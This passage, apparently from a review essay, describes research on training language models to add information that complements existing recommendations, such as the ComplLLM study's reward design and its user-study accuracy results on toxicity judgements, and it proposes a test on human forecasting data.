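In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pick out facts in a text that would improve on an existing recommendation. For a heart diagnosis, the recommendation might be an image model's estimate from an X-ray, and the text might be a radiologist's report. A language model first lists findings that occur in the training texts. A regression then estimates how much each finding would improve the best possible decision for someone who already has the recommendation.

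The fine-tuned model first learns to name the smallest useful set of findings for each case. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for findings that improve the decision on that case. It gets no reward for findings that the text doesn't support, or for findings that the recommendation already reflects, even if they are true and important.

In one test, the recommendation came from human raters in a single demographic group. The task was to decide whether a conversation with a chatbot was toxic, and the majority judgement of all raters counted as the correct answer. The 232 participants each judged 28 conversations with different kinds of help.

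| Help shown with the recommendation | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| A trained model's direct prediction | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

The 11-point improvement is large, though accuracy remained low. The direct predictions contained the most useful information in principle, but people did no better with them. This suggests that people found it easier to use a specific observation they could check against the conversation. The "correct" answer was a majority opinion, so the test cannot show whether the method would correct a mistake that most people make.

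The reward in ComplLLM also avoids a weakness of asking for opposite errors. Amin and colleagues point out that a model can become more accurate by improving on things an expert already knows, which hardly helps the expert. ComplLLM's reward does not increase when a model improves in this way, or when it is wrong where people are right.

Rewarding difference by itself has been less successful. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models one after another using negative correlation learning, an older method for making a group of networks disagree. Each model was rewarded for predictions unlike those of the earlier ones, but the paper found no major improvement. The experiment tested differences between models, so it doesn't show whether training against recorded human errors would work.

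A direct test would need many questions with known outcomes and human forecasts made without the model's help. The 43 TESS experiments are probably too few to train on, but the markets and crowds that Tiwari and colleagues used supplied 4,454 suitable questions. A developer could train a model to reduce the error of the combined forecast on the earlier questions, then test it on the later ones. Comparing it with a model trained only for its own accuracy would show whether training for the combined forecast was worthwhile.
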